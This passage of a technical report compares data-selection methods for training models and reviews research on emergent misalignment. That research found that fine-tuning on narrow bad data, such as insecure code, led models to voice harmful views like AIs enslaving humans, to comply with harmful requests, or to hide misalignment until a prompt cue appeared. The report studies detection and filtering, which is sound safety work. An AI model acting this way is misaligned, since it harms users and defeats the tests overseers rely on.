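The main objection to influence methods is that most of the favourable results come from experiments that use small pools, compare against weak alternatives and leave out the compute needed for selection. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed pool size by selecting 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 or 5.8 million. They trained a separate Llama-2-7B model for each of seven tasks. The next table gives the average score over these tasks.

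| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| NV-Embed similarity | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR similarity | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD measures how much a question helps the model predict its answer. NV-Embed and GTR are separate embedding models, while RDS+ uses the hidden states of the model the developer will train. The two perplexity methods and IFD did worse than random selection, and even worse with the larger pool. The best selection from a larger pool is at least as good as the best from a smaller pool drawn from it, so a method that does worse with the larger pool must be picking the wrong examples.

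LESS did beat random selection. The team lacked the resources to run it on the larger pool, so the results there aren't evidence against it. It scored 2.2 points lower than RDS+, mostly because of one programming test, where it scored 19.6 and RDS+ scored 31.8. Without that test, the gap is about half a point. The team also tried several versions of RDS+ before choosing one, but ran LESS with its developers' code.

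Comparing hidden states worked well here, but RDS did worse than random selection in the tests by Xia and colleagues. Two differences between the versions may explain this. The earlier version used only the hidden state of an example's last token (a word or part of a word), while RDS+ uses a weighted average over all the tokens. The earlier version also compared candidates with an average of the target examples, while RDS+ selects the best match for each target example in turn. Matching individual examples also worked better for BETR.

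Ivison and colleagues then selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once. RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 44.5 for simple random selection. Drawing equally from each source therefore achieved nearly half of RDS+'s gain over simple random selection. RDS+ also slightly beat a hand-built mixture (49.5) and did about as well as training on the whole pool.

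A poorly chosen target can still make RDS+ worse than random selection. The team used questions from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, as the target instead of examples from the seven tasks. This worked nearly as well with the first pool, scoring 50.4. With a newer pool and model, it scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for ordinary RDS+.

### Counting the cost of selection

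In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) compared methods at equal total compute, counting both selection and training. A forward pass processes an example once to find its loss. Computing the example's gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and so does training on it. Scoring a pool with gradients therefore takes at least as much compute as training on the whole pool once, if the same model does both.

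Suppose a developer wants 5,000 examples from a pool of 100,000. With a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring the pool takes the equivalent of 300,000 forward passes and training takes 15,000. The same compute could train the model on 105,000 examples, more than the entire pool. If the 7-billion-parameter model selects data for a model ten times as large, scoring takes only as much compute as training the larger model on 10,000 examples. LESS takes more compute than this estimate because it computes gradients for several saved copies of the model.

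Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on MMLU and BBH. LESS did best when they counted only the compute used for training. Once they included the compute used to select the data, keyword search and a small embedding model were better choices for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS became worthwhile only at 70 billion, with a 7-billion-parameter model used for selection. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity to be worthwhile, and about 10 times as large for LESS. A developer can also spread the compute for the gradients across several targets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best methods at 10 target tasks and beat them at 20.

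Even RDS+, which needs no gradients, has to process the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues found that it was a better use of computation than training on extra random data only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more.

Methods that need less computation, such as TACS and Influence Distillation, partly answer this objection, as does evidence that small models can select data for large ones. Besides saving computation, selection can produce a better model than training on the whole pool. Yin and Rush's formula can't capture this, because they assumed that every method eventually matches the performance of training on the whole pool. For Mistral-7B, training on the 5% chosen by LESS beat training on the whole pool on every test, and RDS+ beat the whole pool after selecting more than a million of the 5.8 million examples. In such cases, a developer can't make up the difference by using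 the computation saved on selection to train on more random data from the same pool, because a growing random sample eventually becomes the whole pool, including any harmful data in it.

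## Fine-tuning data that changes a language model's behaviour elsewhere

A developer who measures a dataset's effect only on the target task can miss harm to the model's behaviour on other tasks. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on bad answers of one narrow kind makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025. Their 2026 paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describes it and reviews the studies that followed.

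### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On new programming requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also changed in ways unrelated to code. For example, when users asked for its thoughts on AI, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

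To measure the change, the team asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another language model rate how harmful the answers were. They left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Because the team selected the questions, the 20% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get such an answer.

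Three control datasets help to identify the cause:

- similar programming requests with secure code as the answers
- the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes
- conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests

None of them led to similar misalignment. The second is the most informative because it kept the same code and changed only the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. If so, a filter that checked only the code could not separate the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

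Emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models, with a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Edward Turner and colleagues also found it in open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the rate rose with size in two of the three model families they tested. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain this harm.

Other narrow datasets have similar effects. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Language models wrote at least part of most of these datasets. In one study, incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but those models often became incoherent too, so the risk from ordinary human errors is less clear.

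### Possible explanations

One hypothesis is that the same internal features contribute to many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens them for one task also affects the model's behaviour on other tasks. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code. The training answers fit both a narrow rule (write flawed code) and a broad one (be an assistant that harms its users), and fine-tuning seems to move the model toward both.

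Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had only learned to predict text, so safety training isn't a necessary part of the explanation. But that model answered every question with code, so they had to present the questions as part of a programming task. This makes it harder to separate the new behaviour from the trained one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why some questions bring out more misalignment than others. Before fine-tuning, a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, could help predict which questions would do so. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in partly similar directions.

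*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also traces the effect to structure that exists before fine-tuning. One of its controls shows that the effect of harmful content is easy to overestimate. A mixture of bad answers from four domains raised the paper's measure by 128 nats over the untouched model, but a benign mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115. A comparison with only the untouched model would have attributed the whole increase to the bad answers, although about nine-tenths of it occurred without them.

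### Mixing in ordinary data

Real fine-tuning sets rarely consist entirely of bad answers. Miles Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, which suggests that diluting bad data with ordinary data is an effective remedy.

Later tests suggest that mixing in ordinary data can hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models the usual questions, then asked them again with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt look more like the insecure-code examples. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

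| Insecure code in the mixture | Format of the questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost harmless when asked ordinary questions. With the Python format, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points, and models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment.

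The format of a prompt indicates whether the training answer is likely to be harmful, just as the hospital indicated how likely disease was in the pooled X-rays. A model can therefore fit both the harmful and the harmless examples by behaving badly only when it sees that cue. The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were harmful recipes, all for fish dishes, and the rest were normal recipes for other food. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

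Fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code didn't solve the problem either. The models could pass the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues. The same kind of test also weakens one of the original controls, because GPT-4.1 models trained on the "educational" insecure code were misaligned when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

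Mixing unrelated data into a harmful fine-tuning dataset doesn't always hide the misalignment it causes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) added unrelated chat data to the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. This slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but never eliminated it, and the type of bad advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

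*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) merged the fine-tuned weights with weights trained on something harmless, instead of diluting the fine-tuning data. Broad misalignment disappeared before the narrow bad behaviour did. But the paper tested for broad misalignment with general questions, and questions of that kind failed to reveal the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

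### Scoring data along a persona vector

If tests after training can miss the harm, it would help to find the responsible examples before training. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method projects the activations for each training response onto such a direction, which means computing their component along it. Earlier in this report, "projection" meant finding the closest mixture of sources.

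*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method for computing a persona vector can start from a plain description of the trait. The method collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get the vector.

This invented example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose two sycophantic responses have activations of (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average (4, 3), and two candid responses have activations of (0, 0) and (2, −2), which average (1, −1). Subtracting the candid average from the sycophantic average gives (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8).

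Now take a training example with prompt x and response y, and let y′ be the response that the model itself gives to x before fine-tuning. If a(x, y) stands for the activations on a prompt and response, the example's score is the *projection difference*:

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The next table scores three examples.

| Example | Activations, training response | Activations, model's own response | Projection, training response | Projection, own response | Difference |
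|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (4, 1) | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (5, −2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

For the first training response, the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. The model's own response projects to only 1.4, so training on this example should make the model more sycophantic. The second training response also has a high projection, but the model already answers that prompt in much the same way, so it has little to learn. The third response differs most from the model's own, but the difference is at right angles to v. It may teach the model something harmful that a sycophancy score can't detect.

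Averaging the differences gives the whole dataset a score of 0.8. A developer can compare datasets by this average, or remove the individual examples with the highest scores.

### Does the score predict the effect of training?

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that Runjin Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data and the resulting changes in behaviour. But a correlation across datasets doesn't establish that the highest-scoring examples cause the change. Testing for causation requires removing those examples and retraining.

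In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They used four datasets in which half of the examples were good and half contained biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait.

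How well projection worked depended on the data. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, it did better on opinions and medical advice than standard influence functions, which use gradients to estimate an example's effect. On the mathematics problems, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler score that left out the model's own response sometimes failed entirely. The team's own method, Concept Influence, did best overall. It uses gradients to estimate how training on an example would change the model's activations along v on a test question.

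Their derivation suggests why projection fails on some data. Ignoring the curvature of the loss, the effect of an example is, apart from sign and scale,

$$v^\top M\,g$$

where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations, and M describes how a change made for the training prompt carries over to the test question. Projection difference drops M, which amounts to assuming that the change carries over unaltered, and uses the gap between the two responses in place of g. The first assumption is more plausible when the training and test prompts are similar. Medical advice is closer to ordinary conversation than arithmetic is, and the overlap that Zhang and colleagues found between shifts on training and test prompts was only partial.

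The main advantage of projection is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with a version that doesn't use the model's own responses, compared with nearly 20 minutes for either gradient method.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English data raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest projections gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This lower "evil" score may come partly from using less data, because the score generally rose with the amount of training data.

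One test can't show whether the discarded 95% would have taught the model other useful skills. Filtering by trait could also remove valuable text on difficult subjects. Slavery and conspiracy theories were among the topics that Concept Influence linked most strongly to the "evil" trait, and honest history writing covers them too.

### Errors in real preference data

The strongest evidence from real data comes from OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data. One of its fine-tuning stages used 378,341 pairs of responses and trained the model to prefer the response marked as better in each pair. Xiao and Aranguri found that this stage made the model comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The compliance rate on their test prompts rose from almost zero to 7.6%.

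To find the cause, they took 150 prompts on which the behaviour had changed and computed a direction by subtracting the activations for the earlier, harmless response from those for the new one. They also computed a direction for each training pair by subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between the two directions, removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The table shows the rate of harmful responses after retraining.

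| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Activation direction | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The activation direction did worst of the three targeted methods with 3,000 pairs and best with 30,000. It cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the ratings. The random rows vary by 1.5 points, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance variation between training runs.

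Many of the highest-ranked pairs had the wrong label. The preferred response complied with a harmful request, and the rejected one refused. An automated grader had chosen the preferred responses, and the harmful examples were unintentional. Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs lowered the harmful rate further, to 1.7%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping the labels of random pairs lowered mathematics accuracy about as much, so the likely cause is that many of the 30,000 labels had been correct. Removing the pairs instead left mathematics and instruction-following scores almost unchanged, though the model may have refused slightly more harmless requests.

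### What filters that read the text can miss

Reading the training examples is an alternative to measuring activations that works even without access to the model's internals. In the OLMo 2 experiment, toxicity ratings worked better than the activation direction for a small number of removals. They did less well with 30,000 removals, probably because the most toxic responses aren't always the ones that cause this behaviour.

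Narrowly harmful data can also be hard to recognise. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether language models can predict from a dataset which kinds of misalignment it will cause. Leading models that were simply asked for a forecast had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A more structured method reached 0.80. It has a language model rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour, then combines those ratings with how common each failure is and how prone the model being trained already was to it.

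When a language model that checks individual examples was shown these forecasts, it caught bad examples it had otherwise missed, especially deliberately poor answers to programming questions. The team also applied the method to 1,000 conversations from the real chat dataset UltraChat that had all passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the conversations the method kept were at least as well aligned as those trained on data filtered by an ordinary text classifier or on all the conversations.

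It isn't clear that these gains came from finding the right examples to remove, because filtering had mixed results when compared with removing the same number of conversations at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned behaviour from 0.13 to 0.09, a difference within the margin of error.

### Traits that nobody thought to name

A persona vector can detect only the trait that the developer names, and the same list of traits may not suit every model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits during fine-tuning to detect emergent misalignment. The best combination of three traits differed between three models, and no trait appeared in all three combinations.

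Xiao and Aranguri found the problem in OLMo 2 without specifying in advance what to look for. They took a sample of ordinary user prompts, calculated how the model's responses to each had changed during fine-tuning, and grouped prompts and training pairs whose directions were similar. In one group, the model had started writing longer replies to greetings, and in another it had started putting titles in bold. A third group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, along with the mislabelled pairs. The method needs the model from both before and after training, so it can't screen data in advance, and a person still has to identify which groups show harmful changes.

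## Selecting data when the future shift is unknown

Methods that match a target or estimate influence on it need a sample of that target, which *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) calls a query set. But models often need to be robust to conditions that nobody has sampled. The team building the road-sign reader may have many photographs from its own city but none from the country where the car goes on sale next year.

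### What choosing for one target costs on another

Suppose the team has 6,000 images, split equally among daylight, night and snow, but can train on only 3,000. The accuracies below are invented.

| Training set | Accuracy at night | Accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random images | 83% | 81% |
| 3,000 images chosen to match night | 87% | 70% |

The matched set is 4 points more accurate than the random one at night and 11 points less accurate in snow. If the car will face only one of these conditions, and night has probability p, the expected accuracy is 70 + 17p with the matched set and 81 + 2p with the random one. The matched set has the higher expected accuracy only if p is above 11/15, or about 73%.

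Losses in practice can be as large. A model trained on text that BETR matched to LAMBADA alone did no better than chance on MMLU. Training image classifiers on noisy images made them more robust to blur but worse in fog.

A developer can also *prune* a dataset by removing examples that seem redundant, without reference to any target. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) removed 10–50% of ImageNet and compared models trained on the rest with people on out-of-distribution images. A model trained on all of ImageNet agreed with people most often overall. On a measure of whether models and people make mistakes on the same images, the pruned models did better than a full-data model trained with the same code. The clearest outlier was another full-data model, which relied heavily on texture, probably because it was trained with different augmentation. So pruning had mixed effects, and the choice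 of augmentation seems to have mattered more.

Selecting data without a target still favours some kinds of examples over others. *TADS* (2026) argues that general-purpose filters for image-text data favour generic, well-formed examples. Another approach is to select for variety, which *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) treats as the main alternative to matching. A third is to prefer difficult examples. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) predicts, but doesn't test, that this will work better than matching under shift, because easy examples contain more shortcuts, such as the word "not" in pairs of sentences that contradict each other. In the instruction-tuning experiments by Ivison and colleagues, however, choosing the text that a model found hardest to predict did much worse than choosing at random.

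### Limiting the worst case

A *coreset* is a small subset meant to train a model nearly as well as the whole dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*, Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) choose a coreset without knowing the future distribution, but assume a limit on how far it can shift. Their method, DRCS, calculates an upper bound on the error for every distribution within that limit, then selects training examples that keep the bound low.

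The method represents a possible future by giving each of n′ validation examples a weight. All the weights start at 1. If night images become twice as common, theirs rise to 2 and the others fall so that the average stays at 1. The allowed futures are all weightings w that satisfy

$$\lVert w-\mathbf 1\rVert_2 \le Q$$

where Q is the limit the developer sets.

DRCS also has to predict what removing training examples would do to the model. Instead of retraining each time, it calculates a region that must contain the new model's parameters. A validation example is "surely correct" if every model in that region classifies it correctly. If p is the share of such examples, the ceiling is

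$$\text{worst-case error} \le 1-p+\frac{Q}{\sqrt{n'}}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The first part, 1 − p, counts every uncertain example as an error. The second allows for uncertain examples becoming more common in the future. The typical (root-mean-square) change in an example's weight is Q/√n′, which we call r.

| Allowed change (r) | Ceiling if p = 90% | Ceiling if p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
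| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 100% |

With p = 90% and r = 0.5, in the worst future the uncertain examples have a weight of 2.5 and the others about 0.83, so the uncertain ones make up 25% of the data instead of 10%.

The ceiling rises quickly as the developer allows larger shifts. Suppose a tenth of the validation images show night scenes and the developer wants to allow for a future in which half do. This requires r = 1.33, and with p = 90% the ceiling is 50%, the error rate of random guessing in a two-class problem. The actual error could be far lower, but the guarantee would no longer be useful. Removing more training examples also widens the region of possible models, which lowers p and raises the ceiling further.

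DRCS picks examples greedily, one at a time, because there are too many subsets to compare. The time for one step of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Tanaka and colleagues tested the method on tabular data and CIFAR-10 and conclude that it works, though they show the results only in graphs. They acknowledge that the guarantee breaks down as the shift or the number of removed examples grows. The guarantee also applies only to two-class problems and to models whose training loss is convex, such as logistic regression. For neural networks the method needs approximations, so the ceiling is an estimate.

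More fundamentally, the method considers only futures that can be represented by reweighting examples the developer already has. If no validation image shows snow, reweighting can't add any. The method also assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't protect against changes in the correct labels. It suits a team whose records already contain the rare cases and who can estimate how much the frequency of those cases might change, perhaps from several past years of data.

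### Epiplexity: how much there is to learn

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do not limit how future data may shift. They prefer training data with a lot of learnable structure because they hypothesize that a model can reuse that structure in settings nobody anticipated.

*Epiplexity*, which Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed earlier in 2026, measures this structure. A program can describe a dataset in two parts, the program itself and whatever information is still needed to reproduce the data with its help. Among all programs P that run within a computing budget T, take the one with the shortest total description:

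$$P_T^* = \arg\min_{P}\big(|P| + \mathbb E[\log 1/P(X)]\big)$$

The epiplexity of the data X is the length of that program, |P*_T|. Repetitive text has low epiplexity because a short program reproduces it. Random noise also has low epiplexity because no program predicts it, so making the program longer doesn't improve the prediction.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by measuring the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. The table gives invented losses for six equal blocks of training text.

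| Data | Loss in each block | Area above the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Random noise | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Informative text | 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2 | 8 |

This estimate is available only after training, which is too late for choosing the data. The selection method of Su and colleagues, EpiSelect, therefore computes a second approximation as the model trains. It replaces the final loss with the current one and fits a curve to the loss on each source of text, which predicts how much another batch from that source would add. The full formula lets each source affect the others, but the fitted effects were mostly small. Without them, the score of source k is

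$$\alpha_k\,(\hat L_k-\epsilon_k)$$

where L̂_k is the predicted current loss, ε_k is the level at which the curve flattens out, and α_k describes how steeply it falls. A source scores highly if the model still has a lot to learn from it and is learning it quickly.

For example, a source with α = 0.3 and a loss 1.0 above its floor scores 0.30, while one with α = 0.1 and a loss 0.5 above its floor scores 0.05. EpiSelect samples each source in proportion to the exponential of its score, so these two would make up 56% and 44% of the next batch before some smoothing. The method adjusts the mixture gently and doesn't drop any source.

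Su and colleagues first checked whether epiplexity predicts performance by training a separate small model on each of the five largest sources in the Pile. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests, which they call suggestive rather than conclusive because there were only five sources. General web pages scored highest on both measures, and scientific papers and computer code scored lowest. But the tests cover everyday situations and school science, so web pages may have produced higher accuracy because they are more similar to the tests. BETR's results are consistent with this explanation, because selecting text that resembled papers or code did worse than no filtering.

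Training on the Pile's web pages alone also beat ADO, a leading method for adjusting the mixture during training. Su and colleagues concluded that the Pile is a poor benchmark for selection and moved to the Common Pile, whose 30 sources are more even in size. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests over three training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
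|---|---|---|
| Sampling in proportion to source size | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 0.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

EpiSelect matched ADO on the small model and beat it by half a point on the larger one, where it also beat proportional sampling on all ten tests. The gain of 1.1 points looks real but small, and fitting the curves took less than 1% of the larger model's training time. "Out-of-distribution" here means that the model had no training on the test tasks. The team didn't compare performance before and after a specific shift, so the results don't show whether the model would be more robust if conditions changed.

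Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for producing data with high epiplexity, and trained GPT-2 on its output. After fine-tuning, the average score on GLUE was 76.7, compared with 73.9 without the synthetic text. But text from an untrained copy of the generator gave 76.0, and most of the gain came from one test, CoLA, on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. GPT-2 also got worse at predicting real text, with perplexity on a collection of web pages rising from 35.1 to 39.4. Whether the synthetic data helped therefore depends on whether the developer wants to fine-tune the model or use it to predict text, but the method was meant to select data without knowing the intended use.

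Su and colleagues say they have no guarantee that maximizing their approximation during training also maximizes epiplexity, and they leave this for future work. The case for epiplexity would be stronger if it predicted performance across dozens of sources after accounting for each source's similarity to the tests, and if the advantage kept growing in models much larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

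### Changing the selection during training

Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agent*, choose a new subset repeatedly as an image classifier learns. A small second network, the agent, looks at the classifier's embedding of each image and gives the image a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier trains on the highest-weighted images, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with two parts:

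$$R = r\cdot\text{loss} + (1-r)\cdot\text{entropy}$$

The loss measures how badly the classifier predicts the image's label. The entropy measures how undecided the classifier is between classes, regardless of the label. The share r is the variance of the losses divided by the total variance of both parts, so the part that varies more between images gets more weight.

An image that the classifier considers equally likely to be a cat or a dog has a loss of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.69. If the classifier gives a cat mislabelled "dog" a 98% probability of being a cat, the image has a loss of 3.91 and an entropy of only 0.10. The loss part therefore favours mislabelled images. For noisy datasets, the team adds a third signal based on whether the image and its label agree.

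Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on the renditions in ImageNet-R and on two other shifted datasets. ImageNet-Hard contains images that many classifiers get wrong, and ImageNet-O contains objects from classes outside the training set. They scored the networks on ImageNet-O by AUPR, which measures how well a classifier's confidence separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

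| Share of images used | ImageNet-Hard (accuracy) | ImageNet-R (accuracy) | ImageNet-O (AUPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.7% | 38.0% | 15.7% |
| 70% | 15.3% | 38.2% | 15.6% |
| 80% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 15.7% | 38.7% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 14.6% | 36.2% | 13.2% |

Every selected set beat the full data, by 0.1 to 1.1 points on ImageNet-Hard and 1.8 to 2.5 on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-O result is weaker than it looks because every score is below chance, which is about 16.67% according to *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023). The classifiers were still no use for recognizing unfamiliar objects, perhaps because ImageNet-O consists of images that tend to mislead ImageNet classifiers. In the 2023 paper, a different model scored above chance, but pruning 30% of ImageNet raised its score only slightly, from 21.98% to 22.61%.

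The table also has no row for random selection. In other experiments, Yang and colleagues compare their method with drawing a new random subset in every pass through the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, using 70% of the images, their method reached 49.4% accuracy and the random subsets reached 43.1%. Without the same comparison under shift, it's unclear how much of the gain in the table came from the agent's choices.

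The full-data baseline may be unreliable as well. In two other experiments, the paper reports two results for training on 100% of the data, which should be equivalent because the selection method has no effect when all the data is used. On an image-segmentation task, the two results are 45.4 and 43.4. That gap is comparable to the gains on ImageNet-R, and the paper gives no error bars for the shifted tests. Accuracy also rose steadily from 60% to 90% of the data and fell only at 100%, as would happen if more data helped and the full-data run had gone badly. Repeating the 90%, 100% and random runs with several seeds would resolve most of this uncertainty.

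The saving in computation is better established. On ImageNet, training with 60% of the images took 85 GPU-hours instead of 140 and gave slightly higher ordinary accuracy (76.8% against 76.4%). But the subset keeps changing, so the developer still needs the whole dataset, and these results don't show that 40% of the images could be thrown away.

### Keeping broad data and paying for validation

The simpler policy is to train on varied data and put the effort into a small labelled validation set that resembles the conditions the model may meet. Broad data has done reasonably well on shifts that its collectors didn't plan for. On renditions and sketches of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues found that models trained on extra data were the most robust, though not uniformly. They caution that the extra data may have contained renditions, as CLIP's did. That possibility also favours breadth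 when the shift is unknown, because a varied collection is more likely to include the condition the model eventually meets.

A validation set needs far fewer examples than a training set. In the tabular study by Rubachev and colleagues, 5,000 target-like rows were about as useful for validation as 40,000. *AgentSSL* (2026) tests much smaller sets. It compares ways of choosing among candidate models by their regret, which is how far the chosen model falls short of the best one available. Choosing with 25 or fewer labels gave much smaller regret than using scores that need no labels. Some label-free scores were erratic, with regrets of 0 and 3% on one group of tasks and 15% and 39% on another. Labelling a few examples picked at random worked very well compared with more elaborate ways of picking them. The study is about scarce labels rather than distribution shift, but a team with a few examples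 from a new place faces the same choice.

Twenty-five labels are only enough to detect large differences in accuracy. If two models have accuracies of 80% and 70% and make their errors independently, the better one scores higher on a 25-example test roughly 80% of the time. If the accuracies are 80% and 78%, that falls to about 57%, and the team would need around 5,000 examples to choose correctly 99% of the time. The team can therefore use a small validation set to detect a dataset that does serious harm, but not to confirm gains of one or two points like those reported for EpiSelect and Data Agent.

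The team still has to guess which conditions to validate on. It can hedge by collecting a few hundred images each of snow, fog and foreign signs, and choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy across them. The team won't notice a shift outside that list until the model is in use. It can then label some of the new images and select again from its broad data for a known target, but if it kept only a coreset, it may have deleted the images it now needs.

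A direct comparison of these policies would fix every training set and model before revealing the test shifts, and give each policy the same budget for computation and labelling. It would also include random subsets and the full data, with several runs of each. DRCS should do best if the new shifts mostly change how common familiar cases are. If epiplexity or the agent's rewards identify data that is useful in general, those methods should beat random subsets on most of the shifts, including ones unlike any validation set. If they beat random subsets on only some shifts and do worse on others, the money is better spent on the validation set.
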